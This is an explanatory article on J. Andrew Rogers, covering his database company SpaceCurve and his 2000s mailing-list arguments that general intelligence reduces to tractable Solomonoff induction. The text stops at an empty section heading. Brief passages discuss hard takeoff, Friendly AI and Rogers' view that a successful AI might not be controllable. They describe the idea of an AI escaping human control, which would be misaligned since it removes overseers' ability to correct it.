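# J. Andrew Rogers on AGI Architecture and Friendly AI in the Mailing-List Debates of the 2000s

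## Who is J. Andrew Rogers, and which debates did he join?

J. Andrew Rogers is a database engineer who founded the Seattle company SpaceCurve and served as its chief technology officer. From the end of the 1990s, he wrote about artificial intelligence on public mailing lists, where programmers, scientists and futurists debated whether anyone could build a machine with general intelligence, how soon, and what would happen next. Rogers held that such intelligence has one mathematical foundation, algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. He said he was writing software based on that theory.

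### Databases, maps and SpaceCurve

Rogers spent nearly two decades as "a consultant and troubleshooter on large database problems", according to John Slitz, who became SpaceCurve's chief executive in late 2011. Slitz gave this description in 2013, in Xconomy's *With $10M, SpaceCurve Readies 'Third Generation' Big Data Platform*. If he was right, the database work reaches back to the mid-1990s and runs alongside the whole mailing-list period. Rogers was also vice president of geospatial systems at Neopolitan Networks, a networking firm in Palo Alto. (Geospatial systems store and search data about places and the things that move through them.)

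GeekWire reported in 2011 that the idea for SpaceCurve came out of research Rogers did for Google Earth. He had noticed that existing databases would not keep up with the coming volume of location data. He told the site that the bottleneck was indexing, because new data came in faster than a database could index them. An index lets a database find a record without reading through all the others, but it has to be updated as new records arrive. Location data is harder to index than names or prices, which can be sorted in a single order. The path of a truck or the outline of a storm has a shape and a size and may overlap thousands of others, so no simple ordering keeps neighbours together.

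SpaceCurve's software was meant to remove that bottleneck. Slitz gave the example of streaming satellite images. The system used each image's latitude, longitude, time and other descriptions to decide where in memory to put it, and users could query it as soon as it arrived. The company aimed to process millions of records per second, continuously rather than in batches. In 2013 Slitz wanted clusters of at least 1,000 machines and ruled out public clouds because moving such large datasets took too long. By December 2014 the company was offering the product on ordinary hardware, in the cloud or on a customer's premises (SpaceCurve, 2014).

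Rogers's own writing from this period is about engineering. In *Crunching Time and Space to Turn it Into Usable Data*, Rogers (2015) defined true real-time processing by the delay between data becoming available and an application reflecting them. He argued that sensor data arrive far faster than the designers of most big-data platforms had assumed. *J. Andrew Rogers*, his author page at the database trade magazine DBTA, describes the core of the product as a distributed index that "preserves spatial proximity across all data sources".

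Sources disagree about when the company began, but the best available date is 2009. That date rests on one news item, Thea Chard's report for Xconomy on an early funding round, though it fits with Xconomy's later report that Rogers and a small group of engineers began proving and refining the design in 2010. A business directory, Zonebourse's *J. Andrew Rogers*, has Rogers and Frank Giuliano founding the company on 29 May 2013. This cannot be right, because GeekWire was already writing about a six-person company with just over $2.5 million from investors in 2011, and in August of the next year SpaceCurve (2012) announced another $3.5 million. The press and the company's own material name Rogers as founder and chief technology officer, while the directory lists him as chairman, president, secretary and treasurer.

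SpaceCurve's connection, if any, to his work on general intelligence is harder to establish. The GeekWire and Xconomy articles describe a database company and do not mention artificial intelligence. SpaceCurve told Xconomy that its technology used "a unique, pattern-based approach", and patterns were a constant theme of Rogers's posts in 2003, but that one word is weak evidence that the database shared a design with his AI work.

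In July 2025, a Hacker News user with the name "jandrewrogers" connected Rogers's two interests in a discussion of spatial intelligence, which the site frontpage reproduces. He wrote that large language models are "sequential induction problems" in the sense of algorithmic information theory, and that the dynamics of physical space do not fit into them. He considered reasoning about space and time critical to general AI, and said his own schooling in the computer science of the problem dated to 2006. When other users asked where this research was, he answered that it belonged to a national security program that did not publish, and added, "That's just my word of course". Outsiders cannot check his claim about the program, and the comment mentions neither SpaceCurve nor the software he described in the 2000s.

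### What the lists were arguing about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to solve problems across many domains. A program that only plays chess doesn't qualify, however well it plays. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, defined general intelligence as the set of domain-independent skills that lets a system acquire knowledge in any domain. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was designing his own system, preferred "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments". A designer who followed Voss's definition, which emphasizes learning, might build a rather different system from one who followed Goertzel's, which emphasizes achieving goals.

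List members used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence begins to drive technological change. The reasoning is roughly that every technology so far has come from human minds, whose abilities have stayed about the same for as long as there has been technology. Once people can build better minds, the source of inventions starts to improve, and past rates of progress become a poor guide to future ones.

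A hard takeoff is a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to far greater ability, usually through self-improvement. An AI that can program as well as its makers could improve its own design, and the improved version would be better at finding further improvements. This loop could still be slow if each improvement were harder to find than the last, or depended on new hardware and experiments that take months. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how fast the process would be in a series of blog posts in late 2008. The fast case gets its nickname, "foom", from the book that collects their posts.

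Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed so that its goals are, and stay, good for humanity. "Friendly" describes the AI's goals, not its manner. Keeping the goals good is the hard part, because a system that rewrites itself could lose or distort them, so a designer has to secure them in every later version as well as the first. A hard takeoff makes this more pressing, since it might leave no time to notice and correct a mistake.

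### The four lists

The Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organization, ran the Extropians list, which continued in the 2000s as extropy-chat. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, listed the group's favourite subjects as spectacular technology, futuristic science and psychology, "anarchocapitalistic ethics" and policy for the remote future, and reported a complaint that members spent too little time on what to do now. Rogers debated there whether ordinary computers could support a mind. In May 2001 Jim Fehlinger, another regular, was sure that the right hardware would not be silicon. Rogers (2001), in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, replied that any reasonable piece of silicon would do, even if it ran too slowly to be useful.

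SL4 was Yudkowsky's own mailing list, named for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he had made up for how strange a future a person can consider calmly. Yudkowsky wrote in a February 2002 announcement, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, that its members usually preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics". In practice, they often argued about how to build a smarter-than-human AI and whether anyone could control it.

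Goertzel ran the AGI list, and many of its contributors were designing systems themselves. In a November 2002 dispute, Goertzel called the general problem of intelligence "unsolvable" without infinite computing power, and Rogers asked what infinite resources had to do with it. Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist whose mathematical model of an ideal agent they were discussing, keeps extracts from the exchange on his page *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*.

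FoRK, short for "Friends of Rohit Khare", was named after the computer scientist who started it. Its members were mostly software people who talked about the web, start-ups, politics and anything else that interested them. The audience for claims about AGI was therefore more general, though still technical, than on a list devoted to the Singularity.

The three futurist lists overlapped heavily, so someone who followed only one would still have met many of the same people and arguments. In June 2006, for example, the scientist Bill Hibbard and Yudkowsky were disputing whether supervised learning and reinforcement, which both train a system by feedback, shared a general flaw that would spoil Hibbard's plan for a safe AI. Hibbard sent his reply, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), to SL4 and copied it to the AGI list, the Extropy Institute's chat list and the World Transhumanist Association.

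### One writer under two names

The posts from December 1999 to September 2003 are signed James Rogers, with an address at best.com. Those from 2004 are signed J. Andrew Rogers, with an address at ceruleansystems.com. Attributing both sets to one man requires some justification.

The best evidence is an exchange on SL4 in April 2004. A member, Elias Sinderson, asked whether a successful AI project could be controlled, mentioned that "James" had asserted it could not, and invited James to expand. J. Andrew Rogers replied in *Re: AI timeframes* (Rogers, 2004), where he referred to "my comment that you were responding to" and explained what he had meant. So at least one reader of the list knew the writer at the newer address as James, and the writer accepted the name.

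The evidence is still slightly incomplete, because Sinderson did not write "James Rogers" or mention the older address, but the subject matter of the posts supports the identification. In *Progress, and One road or many to AI?* (Rogers, 2003), James Rogers told SL4 that he had worked for years on software for Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every program consistent with the data and gives shorter ones more weight. Fourteen months later, in *Structure of AI* (Rogers, 2004), Rogers, signing as J. Andrew, told extropy-chat that the whole problem of general AI reduces to making this kind of induction tractable, meaning achievable with the time and memory of a real computer. Few people held that view in 2004. The surname, forename and list also match, so the identification is very probable, although he does not say outright in any known post that he used both signatures.

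Identifying the mailing-list poster with the Rogers of SpaceCurve depends on the full name, J. Andrew Rogers, which appears in both places. The Hacker News account gives some support, since its owner writes about both algorithmic information theory and spatial databases in one comment. But a username is weaker evidence than a signed post with an address, so the 2025 remarks are only probably his.

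Hutter removed the names from his extracts of the AGI list, so attributing them takes care. In one, the writer expresses admiration for the work of Hutter and his colleague Jürgen Schmidhuber "with some reservations". This is certainly by James Rogers, because Goertzel quoted the same words under that name in his reply. In another, the writer estimates that human-level AGI is feasible on silicon. It reads like Rogers's next reply to Goertzel, but that attribution is inferred from the views expressed and the extract's place in the conversation.

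### The surviving posts

His main surviving posts on AI from these years are the following.

- December 1999, Extropians: Rogers on consciousness and self-awareness in AI systems.
- 18 December 2000, Extropians: Rogers, in *Re: Finite state machinery*.
- 6 May 2001, Extropians: Rogers to Fehlinger on hardware, with a second Rogers reply in the same thread that month.
- January 2002, Extropians: Rogers, in *Re: Jaron Lanier Got Up My Shnoz on AI*, and on 28 January Rogers, in *Re: Singularity and AIs*.
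- February 2002, Extropians: Rogers, in *Re: AI:This is how we do it*.
- November 2002, AGI list: the exchange with Goertzel, partly preserved in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*.
- 10 September 2003, SL4: Rogers on "one road or many" and on the progress of his software.
- 16 September 2003, SL4: Rogers, in *Pattern representation and Solomonoff*, the technical sequel.
- 10 April 2004, SL4: Rogers to Sinderson on control.
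- 21 November 2004, extropy-chat: Rogers to Samantha Atkins, who had asked for reading on the mathematics.

The record is partial. Some of these posts answer or continue earlier messages, and in April 2004 Rogers mentioned but did not restate a more rigorous argument about the limits of control that list members had already discussed at some length. In November 2002 he also told Goertzel that he was not at liberty to explain some of his assertions in detail, and Goertzel replied that this did not make for a very interesting conversation.

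## Why did he think general intelligence rests on algorithmic information theory?

Rogers believed that mathematicians had already described a perfect general intelligence, and that the remaining work was to find a version a real computer could run. The description starts from a measure of how simple a piece of data is.

### From short programs to an ideal agent

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a universal computer (one that can run any program) output x. In 2003 Rogers gave the SL4 mailing list the example of an endless stream, "1947194719471947...", which one line of Python can produce. A program that outputs a string of random digits usually has to contain more or less the whole string. Most strings are like this. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits but only 2,047 programs of 10 bits or fewer, so at most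 about one in 512 of those strings has a program half its length or shorter.

No algorithm can compute K in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one would have to know what every shorter program outputs, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which ones. People therefore approximate K. Hutter's survey, *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), mentions Lempel-Ziv compression, the family of methods behind zip files. Such a compressor would shrink the 1947 stream because it looks for repeats. It would find almost no repeats it could use in the digits of pi, although a short program generates those too.

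Solomonoff induction uses program length to make predictions. Imagine feeding a universal computer a program made of coin flips. Each bit has a probability of one half, so the chance of flipping any particular program p is 2^-|p|. Solomonoff's prior, M(x), is the chance that the computer's output begins with the data x:

M(x) = Σ 2^-|p|, where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x.

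The probability of the next symbol is M of the data with that symbol appended, divided by M of the data so far. Suppose only two programs fit the data, a 10-bit one that repeats 1947 forever and a 20-bit one that switches to new digits at the next step. The short program has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the long one, so the method gives the pattern about a 99.9% probability of continuing. If the digits change anyway, the short program no longer fits the data and the long one gets all the weight.

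The real sum includes every program, and its predictions converge rapidly on the true probabilities as long as some computable process generates the data. Very few learning methods have such a broad guarantee. In *general patterns induction*, Shane Legg told the AGI list that the error rate falls to zero faster than 1/n, where n is the number of bits the system has seen.

The drawback is the time the search takes. There are 2^100 programs of 100 bits, or about 1.3 × 10^30, and 100 bits is about a dozen characters of text. A computer that tested a billion billion programs per second would need roughly 40,000 years to test them all, and every extra bit doubles the time.

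AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, adds decisions to Solomonoff's predictions. In each cycle, the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward. In chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. AIXI considers every program q that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards so far, given the actions it took, and treats each as a possible environment with weight 2^-|q|. It then chooses the plan π with the highest value of Σ 2^-|q| × R(π, q), where R is the total future reward from following π in environment q.

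The weights let AIXI balance an environment's simplicity against the points at stake. Suppose pulling a lever earns 1 point in a 10-bit environment and loses 100 points in a 20-bit one, and both environments fit the agent's history. AIXI pulls the lever because the first environment counts 1,024 times as much. If the possible loss were 2,000 points, AIXI would not pull it.

AIXI is uncomputable, like the prediction method it uses. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to length l that run for at most time t in each cycle. It does at least as well as any other agent within those limits, but its computation time is of the order of t × 2^l, so a length limit of 100 bits again multiplies the time by about 1.3 × 10^30.

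### The argument of 2004

Rogers was already using these ideas in May 2001. On the Extropians list, François-René Rideau had argued that real agents can only approximate a Solomonoff predictor, so they must all be irrational when a problem is complex enough. Rogers agreed, and added that a predictor with too little data or memory can do worse than a coin flip. For example, a program that remembers only the last digit and always guesses a repeat will get 010101 wrong at every step. He thought one could calculate the best possible accuracy for a given problem and perhaps measure irrationality as the shortfall from it.

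Rogers made the argument most fully in his extropy-chat post of November 2004. Samantha Atkins had mostly found work by Gregory Chaitin, a founder of algorithmic information theory, and Rogers directed her to Hutter and Schmidhuber instead. He wrote that universal induction and decision theory combine into a universal mathematical definition of intelligence, from which one can derive provably optimal predictors and decision makers. Every intelligent system must in some way be a derivative of that definition, he said, but the pure form is "utterly intractable", mainly because of the induction. He therefore reduced general AI to tractable induction, an old problem in theoretical computer science.

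If this is right, AI researchers should not treat vision, language and planning as separate subjects with separate solutions, because each is a case of finding short descriptions of data and acting on them. Rogers had defended the same view on SL4 a year earlier with an analogy to transport. An engineer who knows only trains will struggle to design an aeroplane, whereas a physicist who understands how to move matter through space can arrive at either by changing the constraints. He thought that AI researchers were like the train engineer, adding one narrow solution to another. The analogy supports him less than it seems to, because the Wright brothers flew more than two centuries after Newton published his laws and still needed wind-tunnel measurements and a light engine.

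Rogers (2009), in *is the mind a computer*, criticized conventional AI more bluntly than before. He called virtually all mainstream AI "baseless", meaning that no strong theory explained why any of it should work. Where earlier research had some validity, he wrote, it could generally be shown to be a very narrow case of the algorithmic model. He compared AIXI to the Turing machine, an abstract computer that theorists use to prove that very different-looking machines are equivalent. Real systems could only approximate either one.

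The "narrow cases" claim has decent support. Legg told the AGI list that most learning methods in statistics and machine learning are, "in some sense", provably computable approximations to Solomonoff induction. Li and Vitanyi, whose textbook Rogers had recommended to Atkins, made a similar case for several standard principles of inference, including maximum likelihood, which picks the hypothesis that makes the data most probable.

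"Baseless" goes too far. Half of AIXI comes from sequential decision theory, which Hutter's survey traces to John von Neumann and Richard Bellman. The same theory underlies reinforcement learning, a mainstream branch of AI. Statistical learning theory also included proofs of how many examples a learner needs well before 2009. Rogers's criticism was more accurate about the algorithms in use. Hutter complained that reinforcement learning methods worked only in restricted settings, were prone to diverge and were often ad hoc.

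### When did universal induction begin?

In the 2004 post, Rogers dated the publication of the basic theory of universal induction to the late 1970s, which is too late. Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) already assigned probabilities to sequences according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print them. Gács and Vitányi's *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009* (2011) calls Solomonoff the first inventor of some of the field's fundamental ideas.

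Rogers's date fits that of the proofs. Solomonoff said in his 1964 abstract that the paper contained few rigorous results, and his selected bibliography, *Ray Solomonoff*, dates the paper with the convergence theorems to July 1978. Rogers probably had the 1978 paper in mind, since he also wrote that people had studied the area thoroughly before its "mathematical formalization".

The earlier date strengthens his complaint that nobody had ever published a useful and tractable approximation to universal induction, because by 2004 researchers had had 40 years to find one. Whether he was right depends on how general an approximation has to be. Hutter counts the minimum description length principle as a practical approximation to Kolmogorov complexity. It picks the hypothesis that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data, and machine learning researchers use it widely. But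 they normally choose a family of models in advance and search only within it, so the method is tractable and useful without being universal.

### Goertzel and the limits of finite machines

Goertzel knew the same mathematics but was more pessimistic about its use. In the November 2002 exchange, recorded in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, he argued that a machine with finite resources will always achieve some complex goals better than others. He had called the general problem unsolvable because only an infinite machine could be equally good at everything.

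Rogers called this the "jack of all trades, ace of none" problem and did not think it was serious. He replied that a properly designed general system would become highly tuned to any class of problems it regularly faced, as people do.

Goertzel accepted this but said the limit remained. Borrowing Chaitin's line about theorems, he said that a ten-pound program cannot solve a twenty-pound problem. Adapting can enlarge the set of problems a machine solves, but any finite machine still solves zero per cent of the problems that can be formulated mathematically. A machine with far less information capacity than the universe can solve only a very small share even of the problems that arise within the universe.

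I think the two men were counting different problems.

Goertzel's total covers every possible problem, and most are like the random strings above, with no pattern for a small program to exploit. Rogers meant the problems a machine encounters, which tend to share patterns and recur. A person who cannot multiply two 50-digit numbers in their head is still generally intelligent. If "general" means the same for machines as for people, Rogers was right that general intelligence does not depend on infinite resources, although this does not help anyone build a generally intelligent machine.

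Goertzel's case against AIXItl as a design is harder to answer. He sketched a simple system that behaves somewhat like AIXItl. It records everything it senses, searches all programs below a certain length for the one with the highest expected score, installs that program and starts again. Hutter's theorem guarantees that AIXItl will be as intelligent as any program of that length, to within constant factors. But those constants include the computation needed to try every other program first, so the guarantee is of little use to an engineer.

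Goertzel still thought the result important. He argued that if intelligence means maximizing some function of a system's behaviour, then creating AGI is basically a problem of using time and memory efficiently. Rogers told Atkins nearly the same thing two years later. Goertzel and Rogers disagreed about whether the theory could help achieve that efficiency. Goertzel thought its practical value limited, while Rogers, if an unsigned extract is his, held that the exponential resource requirements were much milder in practice than people believed. In his essay *Intelligence, Mind*, Goertzel reported that some people thought the assumption of near-infinite resources led into "a fantasyland of no relevance to practical system design".

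### Does every working system derive from the ideal?

Rogers's argument is weakest where it moves from "an ideal agent can be defined" to "every intelligent system derives from it". The mathematics sets an upper bound on performance. Legg (2008), in a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, treated universal agents as a limit on what computable agents can achieve, and universal agents need infinite resources to reach that limit. Such a bound applies to every agent, regardless of how it works or where its design came from.

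Rogers's word "derivative" could also mean that every working system approximates the ideal. That is easier to defend, but it is nearly empty if any system that predicts better than chance counts as an approximation. It would support Rogers's conclusion only if the ideal helped designers find better systems, which it might. Hutter compares AIXI to minimax, the procedure for perfect play in chess, which also takes far too much computation to run in full. Chess programmers did build on minimax, by searching a few moves ahead and estimating the value of the positions they reached. But minimax did not include a method for making those estimates, and the strength of their programs depended heavily on them. Rogers's programme was a reasonable bet that the ideal would help with induction as minimax had helped with chess, but he presented it as something that "we can show".

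Yudkowsky replied to the 2004 post within hours, criticizing AIXI itself as an ideal. AIXI assumes that the agent is separate from the universe except for one input channel and one output channel, so it cannot model how hitting itself on the head with a hammer would affect its thinking. He also pointed out that maximizing expected utility is a special case of decision-making that does not describe humans. This is awkward for Rogers because humans, the clearest example of general intelligence, live inside the world they reason about and do not consistently maximize anything. It is therefore unclear in what sense they derive from AIXI.

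The claim of provable optimality is also too broad. It holds well for prediction, but in 2009, five years after Rogers's post, Hutter wrote that for action "a convincing notion of optimality is still lacking". AIXI earns the highest expected reward on average across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily, but another agent may do better in a particular environment.

That average depends on the choice of universal computer. Changing computers alters every program's length by at most a constant, which hardly matters for very long programs but can matter a great deal for short ones. On a computer with a different instruction set, the 20-bit program in the example above might be the shorter of the two, which would reverse the prediction. Legg and Hutter turned the average into a formal score for machine intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In *Distribution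 of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), Hibbard showed that the score is biased unless the allowed universal computers are restricted.

Hutter and Legg have since returned to the question with colleagues at Google DeepMind in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026). They still regard AIXI as the best available account of the upper limit of machine intelligence, but say that practical, scalable algorithms derived from it remain "elusive" and that the theory is not the main driver of modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, which does not immediately show how to build a combustion engine. They also accept that AIXI cannot model itself as part of its environment, which was Yudkowsky's objection, and cite a 2025 extension of the theory that addresses this.

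Genewein and colleagues do connect the theory to large language models. Developers train these models to give high probability to the next piece of text, which is equivalent to compressing the text. A piece with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to encode, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Genewein and colleagues therefore suggest that one can view this training as an approximation to universal compression that improves with scale. They also cite recent results showing that the predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does, which fits Rogers's view that induction is the central problem. However, they call the arguments that current methods can lead to superintelligence incomplete and inconclusive, and note that today's models remain weak at continual learning and robust planning. They also think that engineers may build superintelligence before anyone has unified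 the theory with practice.

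## What did he say he had built, and how would it scale?

On 10 September 2003, Rogers wrote on the SL4 mailing list that his software could find and store patterns, including those in English text, at a level comparable to human ability. He described the system as an "extremely scalable Solomonoff induction engine" and said that the hard part was mostly done. If so, he was already close to achieving tractable induction, the problem to which he reduced all of general AI the following year.

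He began the post by answering list members who thought there were many ways to build AI. He compared them to an automobile engineer who has to cross an ocean. The engineer attaches a hull to a car, tries wings when that works badly, and ends up with "flying car-boats".

Rogers also argued that good solutions must overlap. If two methods each solve 80% of all problems, both solve at least 60% of them. He also claimed that methods that solve largely the same problems will work in largely the same way. That doesn't follow, because mergesort and quicksort can both sort any list but use quite different steps. He allowed one exception, a fundamental disagreement about what counts as AGI, and AGI designers did disagree about that, as the definitions of Voss and Goertzel show.

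### The engine and the move to C++

Rogers designed the engine in Python, whose memory management was too slow and wasteful for large tests. A couple of days before the post, he finished porting it to C++. On his development machine, a 533 MHz G4, the new version ran at least 1,000 times faster and used memory at least ten times more efficiently.

Earlier designs had converged less than they should have, or had failed on data in which Rogers knew people find patterns. He reported that after some small refinements, the engine converged on essentially every test corpus that should show convergence, including English. He stayed up for hours feeding it junk to see what it would do. Its main remaining limit was memory.

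Porting a program does not change how fast its resource use grows. In an exhaustive search, each extra bit of program length doubles the time, so a thousandfold gain in speed allows about ten more bits. If memory use also doubled with each bit, ten times the memory would allow little more than three. Yet Rogers said that convergence on language had not been very clear until he got the extra memory. For such a modest increase to matter so much, the engine's memory use on English must have been growing far more slowly than doubling with each bit.

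### What "convergence" meant

Specialists normally say that a predictor converges when its probabilities approach the true ones. That June, Solomonoff (2003) used the word this way in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* to describe theorems showing that his methods tend to give good probability estimates. *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) builds on the same sense in discussing what would make a predictor universally reliable.

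Rogers used "converge" to mean that a system needs less and less additional memory for each new character, because it has found patterns and encoded them compactly. Six days after the announcement, he conceded that the word was "perhaps unfortunate" and explained it with his stream of repeating digits, 19471947 and so on.

He compared three ways to store the stream. The simplest keeps every character. A smarter program learns the pattern "1947" and stores one reference to it instead of four characters. The smartest also looks for patterns among the references, then among the references to those, so that a single symbol can stand for two repeats, then four, then eight, and after ten doublings more than a thousand.

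Rogers then made the stream harder by changing the four digits at random after every 1,000 repeats and restarting the whole sequence after 1,000 different patterns. One pass is 4 million characters long. The table gives rough figures for the memory each method needs, assuming, as he did, that a reference takes as much room as a character. The last row also assumes that the program builds its layers by doubling.

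| Method | Memory for the first pass | Extra memory for the second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Store every character | 4 million | 4 million |
| Store references to patterns | about 1 million | about 1 million |
| Store patterns of references | about 25,000 | almost none |

Suppose the machine has room for 2.5 million items. The simplest program fills its memory during the first pass, before the sequence repeats, so the changes of digits appear random. The second program has room for two passes. The layered program has room for many more and can use the repetition as soon as it begins. Rogers cared so much about memory because a system that runs out too early cannot discover a long pattern, even if its method would have recognized it.

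Rogers noted that the layered method does worst of the three on truly random data, because it uses memory on models that save nothing. He also warned that he had written the post late at night and might have got the method's overhead formula wrong.

Rogers overstated the novelty of the layered method when he said it existed only in the mathematics of algorithmic information theory and in his own code. In 1997 Craig Nevill-Manning and Ian Witten had published Sequitur, a compression algorithm that replaces any repeated pair of symbols with a new symbol, then looks for repeated pairs among the new symbols too. The grammar it produces contains no repeated pair, much as Rogers said his data structure would contain almost no duplicate patterns. He claimed more than this for his engine, which he said was nearly optimal and also indexed every pattern it had seen. He said this was much harder to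 achieve than it sounds because the overhead was difficult to control.

### The resource exponent

Rogers used a "resource exponent", which he did not define, to measure how much memory the engine needed. He wrote that memory requirements in Solomonoff induction grow exponentially with the complexity of the system being modelled. He also wrote that lower entropy in the data (less new information per character, on average) reduces the effective exponent, and that a system converges when the exponent is below 1. These statements are hard to fit into one formula.

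The exponential part makes sense for a program that predicts each character from the ones before it. Twenty-six letters and a space can form 27^4, or 531,441, sequences of four characters and about 282 billion of eight. Real text uses only a small fraction of them. If each character carries two bits of new information, there are about 2^16, or 65,536, typical sequences of eight. More predictable data needs a much smaller table, but the table still grows exponentially as the sequences get longer, and nothing special happens when the exponent passes 1.

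Something does happen at 1 in a power law, so this is the more natural reading of his test for convergence:

memory = c × D^a

Here D is the amount of data, a is the exponent and c is a constant. If the exponent is 1, a thousand times more data needs a thousand times the memory. At 0.8 it needs about 250 times as much, so the memory per character falls to a quarter. At 1.2 it needs about 4,000 times as much, so the memory per character quadruples. With ten times the memory, the engine could take in about 18 times as much data at 0.8, but only about 7 times as much at 1.2.

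An exponent of 0.8 could not hold indefinitely for English text. Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, cites Claude Shannon's 1950 estimate that written English contains about one bit of information per character. A program that starts at eight bits per character would reach two bits after a thousandfold increase in data and half a bit after a millionfold increase. Half a bit is below Shannon's estimate and too little to reproduce the text exactly, as Rogers required in his September examples. Long before that point, memory would have to start growing in proportion to the data again. Rogers may well have seen an exponent below 1, but only over some range, and he did not say how large his English corpus was.

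Rogers had made a bolder claim two years earlier, in November 2001, when he told the Extropians that a linear increase in memory allows an exponential increase in the size of the model an intelligence can handle, with equal accuracy. He had reached this result in 2000 and discussed it in private forums. The claim is true of the 1947 stream, where one more doubling covers twice as many repeats, but it cannot be true of models in general. An extra bit of memory doubles the number of models a machine could hold, but the machine still holds only one of them, and that model can be only about one bit more complex than before.

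The unsigned extract in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)* that calls human-level AGI feasible on silicon also relies on a small exponent. Its writer labels the claim "my estimate" and adds that the resource requirement "does hit a ramp sooner than later". Rogers also emphasized the exponent ten months later, which makes him a likelier author, but no signed copy confirms it. The extract gives no value for the exponent and no calculation, so it is evidence of little beyond the writer's confidence.

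### Could anyone check the results?

Rogers said the engine's performance was now "very close to the theoretical limit". Nobody could have established this for English text, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Rogers could have tested the engine on data he had generated himself, since he would then know a short program for it. He could also have meant the limit for some restricted class of models, but he did not name one.

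The comparison with humans was easier to test. Shannon based his estimate partly on how well people guess the next letter of a text, so a human figure in bits per character already existed. Rogers gave no such figure for his engine. He also published no code and did not identify his test data.

Secrecy explains only some of this. Rogers may still have been under the restrictions he had mentioned to Goertzel in 2002, but he could have compressed a public file and reported the size without revealing how the program worked. Compression researchers had been comparing programs on the Calgary corpus, a standard set of files, since the late 1980s. A good result would have given the list a reason to believe him. The test would also have shown him whether he was further from the limit than he thought.

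The technical sequel of 16 September is his last known post about the engine's performance. In November 2004 he complained to Atkins that nobody had published a useful and tractable approximation to universal induction. He could have written this whether his engine had worked but remained unpublished or had disappointed him, and the surviving posts do not show which.

### Language models as compressors

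Large language models have since learned a great deal by predicting text, which amounts to compressing it. To turn a model into a compressor, programmers add an arithmetic coder, which uses the model's probabilities to encode the text as bits. The result is only marginally longer than the ideal length, as *Information Capacity* (2025) explains. The receiver runs the same model to recover every character.

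The results are far better than those of older methods. *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026) measured classical compressors at a ratio of about 1.7 to 1.9 on 512-character chunks of text, or more than four bits per character if each starts as eight. It cites work showing that large pretrained language models are near-optimal compressors of text. Short chunks are hard for the older programs because they can use only repetition within the chunk, while a language model can also use what it learned in training.

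*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) describes a method that can sometimes encode a chatbot's response in fewer than ten bits, if the wording may change but most of the meaning is kept. Ten bits can distinguish only 1,024 messages, so nearly all the content must come from the models at either end. In 2003 Rogers used a stricter standard, requiring exact recovery and counting the memory taken up by the model. *Information Capacity* makes a related correction. Larger models compress better but use more computation, so it scores models by how well they compress relative to the computation they use.

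Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) constructs a prior from a language model and argues that this prior never exceeds Solomonoff's and approaches it as the training loss falls. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues the opposite. The difference matters for data like the digits of pi, which Solomonoff induction will eventually compress but a system that has learned only statistical regularities will not.

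Language models support Rogers's belief that efficient compression of ordinary text is a route to broad ability, but we can't tell from them whether his engine worked. They are neural networks, and in June 2001 Rogers wrote that he was not "a particularly big fan" of those, although he admired how a brain does everything by organizing simple units.

### Why not run it across the Internet?

In a June 2001 dispute with Yudkowsky on the Extropians list, Rogers had already argued against borrowing memory from thousands of computers, even if memory was the bottleneck. He expected the core of an AI to be small, under 50,000 lines of code, with most of the features on a typical designer's checklist taking only a few thousand lines of C++. But the structures it created would be vast, and their parts would depend so strongly on one another that the AI would be hard to distribute.

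One obstacle is Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that cannot be split up limits the gain from extra machines. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, a thousand computers finish less than ten times as fast as one. Distance makes this worse because a read from local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while a round trip across the Internet can take 100 milliseconds, a million times as long.

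Yudkowsky replied that an AI is a system made of many algorithms. A seed AI, which can improve its own code, could rewrite a component that ran badly over the Internet. Some thoughts would still need constant, unpredictable communication between their parts, so those would have to stay in one place while the rest could be distributed. Rogers answered that the part kept in one place would still limit the system's speed. He thought it was only worth distributing work that had almost no effect on the AI's core operation.

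Copying the data to the outside computers would not work either. If a thousand machines hold copies and one of them changes an entry, the others must either wait for the update, which slows them down, or carry on with an outdated value, which risks errors. Rogers said that keeping the copies consistent was possible but greatly reduced scalability, even for narrow sets of data. He was objecting as a database engineer, and the objection is a good one wherever the data keep changing.

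How well a system can be split across machines depends on its design. Exhaustive Solomonoff induction would split fairly well, because each machine could test its own batch of programs against the same fixed data and report only the ones that fit. The engine Rogers described in 2003 would be much harder to split. It saved memory by storing each pattern once and pointing to it from everywhere else, so a reference on one machine could lead to a pattern on any other.

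## How soon did he expect AGI, and did he think it could be made Friendly?

Rogers wrote more about the machines an AI would need than about when anyone would build one. No known post of his gives a date for AGI or the odds of reaching it by a certain year. His May 2001 views on hardware and on growth across the Internet are the best guide to what he expected.

### Does AI need special hardware?

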